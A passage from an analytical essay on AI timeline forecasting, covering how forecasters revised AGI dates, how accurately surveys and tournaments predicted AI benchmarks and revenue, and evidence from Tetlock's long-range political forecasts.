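Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The question is also about when a majority of the panel will agree, which could be some time after the system appears.

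These dates were collected only once, so they can't show a revision. But the panel answered another question twice, nine months apart, about how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

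This is the clearest evidence in these records that forecasters changed their minds, because the people, the wording and the deadline stayed the same. The change was small, with about 74% of participants staying within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. The superforecasters started lower and closed about half of their gap with the experts. They may have been slow to recognise AI's importance, or both groups may have been responding to the same nine months of news from different starting points.

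### Metaculus and FutureSearch's chart

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), describes a single system that can do various tasks a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include solving the maths section of the SAT from pictures and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in about mid-2022 and January 2026 a year later.

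That median has since slipped to September 2027 on Metaculus. A forecast has to move once its date passes without the event, so the slip doesn't mean that forecasters have become more sceptical about AI. It may also reflect the question's wording. The question can't resolve until someone runs the tests on a single system, and a company with a very capable model may not be interested in testing it on Montezuma's Revenge.

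The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass several tests. According to a copy of the question on another site, one test is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the system as an AI and both sides can send images and audio. The table uses stored copies of the Metaculus forecast, two of them from the Longterm Wiki.

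| Copy from | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | August 2032 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

The median date forecast on Metaculus moved later by three years during 2025 and then most of the way back. Anyone can forecast on the site, and the number of people who had forecast on this question grew from 1,437 to about 1,900 over the period. Some of the movement may come from newcomers, or from regulars who stopped updating.

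FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) avoids this problem by following individuals. Its chart covers 13 people, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Ajeya Cotra and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, along with Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Each forecast is for when most purely cognitive labour can be automated with better quality, speed and cost than human work. Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, while those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and others moved later. Every forecast updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

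The chart's author concedes that the shared definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. The fifteen forecasts that moved together are also far from independent judgments that the evidence had changed, because the forecasters see the same results and read one another's work. Kokotajlo, for example, set one of his August estimates partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, who is also on the chart.

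### Overreaction or mixed evidence?

Forecasters who move their dates later and then earlier again may be overreacting, or they may be responding reasonably to mixed evidence. In 2025 there was a specific reason for doubt. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that AI had started improving faster in 2024 and nobody could tell whether this would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the fast trend and the slow one. Later results favoured the fast trend, so it was then right to move the dates earlier.

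The movement test gives a rough check for overreaction, since the squared moves plus the remaining variance should on average equal the starting variance. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about 17 months in early 2026 and 7 more by August. His August forecast put 80% of the probability between January 2027 and April 2030, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 15 months. These figures imply a standard deviation of about two years at the end of 2025. The calculation treats the median as the expected date and the distribution as a bell curve. Two years is modest uncertainty for an event four years away, so his moves don't suggest overreaction. Lifland's moves suggest it even less, because his 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

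A comment on AI Futures Project's April update is further evidence that forecasters' numbers are noisy. One forecaster said their views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked again at their own figures and decided they were close to Lifland's on both milestones. They added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If reconsidering can move someone's date by a year without any news, a change of a few months between quarterly updates may be noise.

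Judged by size alone, the November revision is harder to defend. In August Lifland gave the easier milestone only a 10% chance by June 2027, and he now thinks the harder one will probably arrive by the end of that year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. Anthropic may have sped up partly by running more experiments on more computers, in which case AI accounts for less of the acceleration. METR's report bears on how fast AI can automate AI research, but not on whether an automated researcher would soon master everything else, which is the step many sceptics expect to be slow.

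Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI speeds up their work by as much as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would sacrifice to keep the newest models, their answers implied a factor of about 1.3. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since they were weighing those models against GPT-5.2 rather than against having no AI.

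When a measurement is very surprising, a forecaster should doubt it as well as the old forecast. Suppose the chance that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times was 4%, and that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if the speedup were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report should then raise the chance to 25%. A starting chance of 20% should rise to 67%. These error rates are invented, but they show that a forecaster who fully adopts METR's figure must have thought it fairly plausible beforehand. The AI Futures Project may well have, since the 4% came from a model that the team had other reasons to distrust.

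Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares some of the worry about overreaction and gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But he thinks many people had underreacted months earlier, when the companies were already describing this acceleration, and were now catching up. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast in the same direction three times in a row during 2026, which fits that view, though three moves are too few to establish it. FutureSearch's author partly admits to underreacting too, because they feel able to predict the direction of their next update.

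Revisions are easiest to judge when the forecaster identifies a specific mistake. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains that he had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times METR's figure. He now thinks it is around 20 times that figure, a claim readers can test without waiting for AGI.

### Why a median date is a poor thing to track

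A median leaves out much of a forecast, as the August figures show. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029, 14 months after Kokotajlo's. Yet *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that both men gave an automated coder a 10% chance by January 2027, so their forecasts are nearly equivalent for someone preparing for very early automation. They differed far more about the slow outcomes, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance by April 2030 and Halstead by January 2050.

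A median can also move later while forecasters become more confident that a technology will arrive by some more distant date. Between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI moved seven months later, but the upper quartile moved 18 months earlier. Forecasters had become less confident of general AI by 2027 and more confident of it by 2038. Greenblatt considered a similar split in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because there was no leap in 2025. He saw the steady trend as a reason to raise his probability for 2033, but didn't think it outweighed the reasons to lower it.

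Small changes in opinion can also move a median a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 48% chance of arriving by 2030 and spreads the rest evenly over the following fifty years. Their median is about 2032. If disappointing news lowers the 48% to 40%, the median moves to 2038. This eight-point change would appear in a headline as a six-year delay.

Giving the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a fixed year avoids these problems. Unlike a median date, this probability shouldn't drift on average, and it can be scored when the year arrives. The team gave a 35–65% probability that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, provided nobody slows development much. That forecast can be scored in about thirteen months, although people may disagree about whether the condition was met.

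## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have resolved. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. People who made forecasts for 2025 came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached. Several results in 2026 have already reached levels that a large expert panel forecast for later dates.

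### Early surveys and contests

From 2021 to 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, which fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Forecasters from the company Hypermind, whom the review calls superforecasters, missed by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

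*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. Their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions with numerical answers.

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones, and their forecasts did surprisingly well. Years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found only one result outside the experts' 90% ranges. They had been too optimistic about the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still couldn't beat people. The article gives a less favorable assessment after considering a second survey from 2022. The forecasts' success is also less impressive if the 90% ranges were wide.

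### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with domain experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament's full report counts 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the two numbers the other way round.)

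In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either experts or superforecasters. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts ended with a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%.

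By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. (For the three benchmarks, this presumably means a score at least as high as the one achieved.)

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
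| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times as much, and the experts 0.60 million.

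Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters of AI progress failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had also done worse than this kind of rule twenty years earlier.

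The institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. It had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. The tournament also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, as a substitute for accuracy on questions that nobody can score for decades. The participants who did best on that measure gave the lowest probabilities of catastrophe from AI, but skill at predicting other forecasters' answers doesn't guarantee skill at predicting what AI will do.

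Some of the tournament's forecasts proved wrong even sooner. The institute had asked about several inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, including the price of computing and the cost of the largest training run. By the time it published its summary, the best estimate of computing prices lay outside the participants' 90% range, and their forecast of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong. Cotra's forecast of computing prices had also missed, but by less. According to the full report, some participants had argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years and that companies were cutting back.

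With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, compared with her original 2050. It also implies roughly a 35% chance by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%. That question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a looser definition that mainly required AI to substitute fully for human labour, and a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060.

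### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Participants could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and about a third of them did. The last column of the table gives the share of those ranges that contained the result.

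| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
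| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across all seven questions combined, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. But calibration differed greatly between the benchmarks, where most ranges were if anything too wide, and revenue, where more than two in five ranges missed the result. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the 86% may refer to the old figure.

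Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. Many people had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

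The forecasters' good benchmark forecasts don't show that AI experts in general would have done as well, because the forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A group that expected slower progress might have made forecasts that were too low on all the benchmarks, as happened in 2022.

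Within this group, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were only slightly less accurate at forecasting benchmark results than people who expected them later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A person can expect AI to get high test scores and still think that the tests are a poor measure of how well it does real work.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked participants answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The median of the earlier answers was about 30% too low and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the combined median.

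Some of the reasoning was careless. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82. Some who gave low forecasts for Cybench described how hard the test was but didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might suggest that the companies' models could help with cyberattacks.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expected faster progress than nearly anyone, did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Each did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than they had predicted, which fits the AI Futures Project's later finding that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

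### Why everyone missed the revenue

An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey gave the companies' combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true year-end figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give nearly $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest arose because participants underestimated growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many of them had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

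Ajeya Cotra made the same mistake, although she came third in the survey. She graded her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. She had forecast revenue of $17 billion. At first she blamed this on misreading the question as asking for total revenue for 2025, which was about $17 billion. Then she realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading wouldn't have mattered.

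Cotra points out that her errors were the opposite of what the usual advice warns about, which is underestimating benchmarks and overestimating real-world usefulness. One year's revenue is weak evidence for a new rule. But the survey's forecasters also did worse on real-world measures in general, overestimating public concern about technology and underestimating the weapons risk. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on these measures.

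Her forecasts for 2026 include ranges, and readers can soon check those too. She gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is near that upper figure. For combined annualised revenue, she gave $110 billion, with an 80% chance of at least $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

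She also listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That now looks like the one she got wrong. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that proofs of a stronger result and of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

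### Ranges that could not all be right

Forecasters' overconfidence can be visible before their questions resolve. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for most of them requested a range that readers were 90% confident contained the answer. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result, even though anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%" (Carlini 2025).

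Carlini found similarly narrow ranges throughout the survey. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. For the programming contest, others gave ranges that ended below the median contestant's level, which Carlini thinks AI had probably passed before they answered.

Carlini's result is stronger evidence than an ordinary count of misses because a surprising development can't explain it. Such a development can make everyone's ranges miss together, and the forecasters may still have been reasonable. In Carlini's data, at least half the ranges would have missed whatever happened. The AI Digest participants did much better, but they were forecasting one year ahead, and giving a range was optional.

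### The expert panel's questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has now asked enough questions for some early checks of accuracy. In August and September 2025, it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed with the experts.

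A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists cited AI's recent gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists replied that an Olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, and some thought that current AI couldn't do creative mathematics.

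About fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, as Williams describes.

Yet the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no. It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he found this rule and gave 2027 a 2% chance. He gave 2030 a 40% chance and 2040 an 80% chance.

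The experts' 10% for 2027 will therefore earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01 (0–1 version), including for those who thought AI would never manage it. If the Clay Institute accepts a solution by the end of 2030, the experts' 20% for that year will score a poor 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. But the institute took seven years to recognise the only solution it has accepted so far, and a similar delay would make 20% for 2030 look like a good forecast for reasons unrelated to AI. For the 2030 question to resolve positively, five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, unless AI solved the problem outright.

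A question without a deadline gives a different impression of what people expected. In late 2024, 225 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. They already found the idea plausible, so the surprise in 2026 was mainly how soon it happened.

In late 2025 the panel also forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already matching the median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so one lucky answer adds nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five problems,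 and the best earlier models had each solved one. The benchmark's problems change and the question counts the best score on any set, so luck can only raise the result.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is a better test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made most of the gain the experts expected for the year.

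The experts' median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. The doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland were using that April would have given a time horizon of about six hours by December. The experts did not expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030, while the superforecasters expected it by 2028. The experts' two medians imply that doubling would slow to roughly once every three years after 2026, although some people may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks.

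Superforecasters may have been too cautious about AI in their own field as well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters there, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The models still have to beat superforecasters rather than match them, but that is a small improvement to make in a year and a half.

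### No change, neglected trends or one surprise?

Superforecasters in the tournament seem to have expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. This hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate technology, which is probably part of why the two groups finished level. Starting from base rates, which usually works in geopolitics, would encourage careful forecasters to lean towards "no change". Such a lean doesn't seem to fully explain the low AI forecasts, though, because the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold also expected carbon capture to grow far more than it did.

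Poor use of trends explains some errors better than others. The panel's time-horizon forecast was below the recent trend, and so were some of the low guesses on Cybench. Revenue forecasters extended the trend, but it then steepened. The Olympiad had hardly any trend to extend in 2022. The tournament's trend rule beat individual forecasters across the full set of 38 questions, but most of those had nothing to do with AI, so its success doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results.

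The tournament's four AI misses also had much the same cause. All four results depended on how quickly language models would improve, and participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but if one development decided them all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised by a development they thought unlikely, and will then miss every question that depends on it.

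Misses in different years are harder to excuse this way. Superforecasters' forecasts were too low in both years of Steinhardt's contests, and again in 2022. By then they had seen AI beat such forecasts, and the machine learning researchers in the contests had adjusted. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted more recently. On the panel, they gave the Millennium problems almost the same chance as the experts did, and they gave earlier dates than the experts for the time horizon.

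The panel's early results still exaggerate how badly its members have done. A question about what AI will achieve by a certain date can be settled early if progress is fast, but stays open until the deadline if progress is slow. The questions settled early are therefore mostly ones on which forecasters underestimated progress. A fairer count will be possible in January, when all of the panel's questions about the end of 2026 come due, including any on which AI has fallen short.

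## Does skill on questions of a few months carry over to decades?

Nobody has yet scored superforecasters on questions that took decades to resolve. The tournament that identified them began only in 2011, and most of its questions closed within months. The evidence on longer horizons comes from forecasts by other people, mainly science fiction writers, professional futurists, and political experts Tetlock surveyed in 1988 and 1997.

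Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the experts in Tetlock's early research came close to random guessing on questions three to five years out. Tetlock sees "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out", apart from obvious things and lucky hits. One reason he gives is that small events can have enormous consequences. An observer could have called Tunisia a powder keg in any year for decades, but nobody could have known that a street vendor's quarrel with the police in December 2010 would set off the Arab Spring.

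The scores behind this warning fell less than it implies. Muehlhauser (2019) looked them up for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review published by Open Philanthropy. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. Calibration barely changed. The experts had little skill at either range, so their scores had little room to fall.

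Muehlhauser's notes also describe an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance in telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This is encouraging, but the 375-day figure includes only questions that stayed open for more than a year, and those may have been easier than the rest.

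### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The best direct evidence comes from a side project from Tetlock's early research. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last questions came due in 2022.

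One set of questions asked whether each of about 20 countries, such as Pakistan, Brazil and Japan, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. The other set, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". They counted forecasters as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. The other forecasters were also highly educated professionals.

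The table gives average Brier scores on the 0–1 version, where lower is better. The last two columns show the scores for always forecasting 0% and for always forecasting the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Always 0% | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
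| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat the non-experts at every horizon. For the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did acquire nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. On borders, expertise made no difference, and both groups' accuracy fell faster with longer horizons than it did on nuclear weapons.

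*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, measured only discrimination, which is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. For countries going nuclear, the experts did this about 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25, while the non-experts' rate fell from 93% to 89%. For borders, both groups' rates fell from about 86% to 75%.

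The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Border changes are harder to forecast because they have many local causes, and few people are experts on both Sri Lanka and Quebec. Expertise should help most when a pattern is regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Treisman also gave the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something easier to forecast over the long range than the short.

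The study is small, and its significance tests overstate its size because they treat 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon as separate cases. Only three countries went nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points. They had to round any probability below 5% down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zeros.

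Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything ten years out. The group that led at five and ten years still led at 25, which is the closest anyone has come to showing that skill carries over. But these were specialists, their shortest forecasts were for five years ahead, and they led on only one of the two subjects. The results don't show whether generalists who are good at three-month questions would have done as well.

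Two of the practices that help in short tournaments also helped here. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and the gain was largest at 25 years, where random error was probably greatest. The more accurate group was also better at adding up risk over time. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by too little to match this rule, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. The rule assumes a steady risk, so it isn't always right. But someone who gives almost the same probability for AGI by 2030 and by 2050 should be able to explain why the risk would nearly vanish in between.

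### How one war would reverse the ranking

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack took place by 2022, so the experts have the better average Brier score on the first two horizons, 0.01 against 0.06 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if an attack had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. A single event would have reversed the ranking without any change in either group's reasoning.

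Proven accuracy is useful for a distant question only if the accurate and inaccurate forecasters disagree about it. The two groups differ over the first 25 years but nearly agree about the century, so this record would not help anyone choose between forecasts for 2097 anyway.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* gets a penalty of −ln(*p*) if it happens. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger gap gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round small risks down to zero, but the score can't be used to tell whether a war that never happened had a 1% or a 20% chance.

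### Scoring old predictions about technology

Muehlhauser reviewed technology predictions made long before Tetlock's tournaments and found it hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could describe a chess computer or something that doesn't exist yet. Others are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to score them. Most come without probabilities or a simple rule's forecasts to compare them with, so even a perfect record might only mean that the predictions were easy.

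Retrospective scoring can also count correct forecasts as wrong. A study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, commissioned by Muehlhauser, treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study scored it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

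*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) describes a narrower project by the research firm Arb, which collected predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts more strictly, treating ambiguous cases and near misses as failures.

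| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving those out | Right, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

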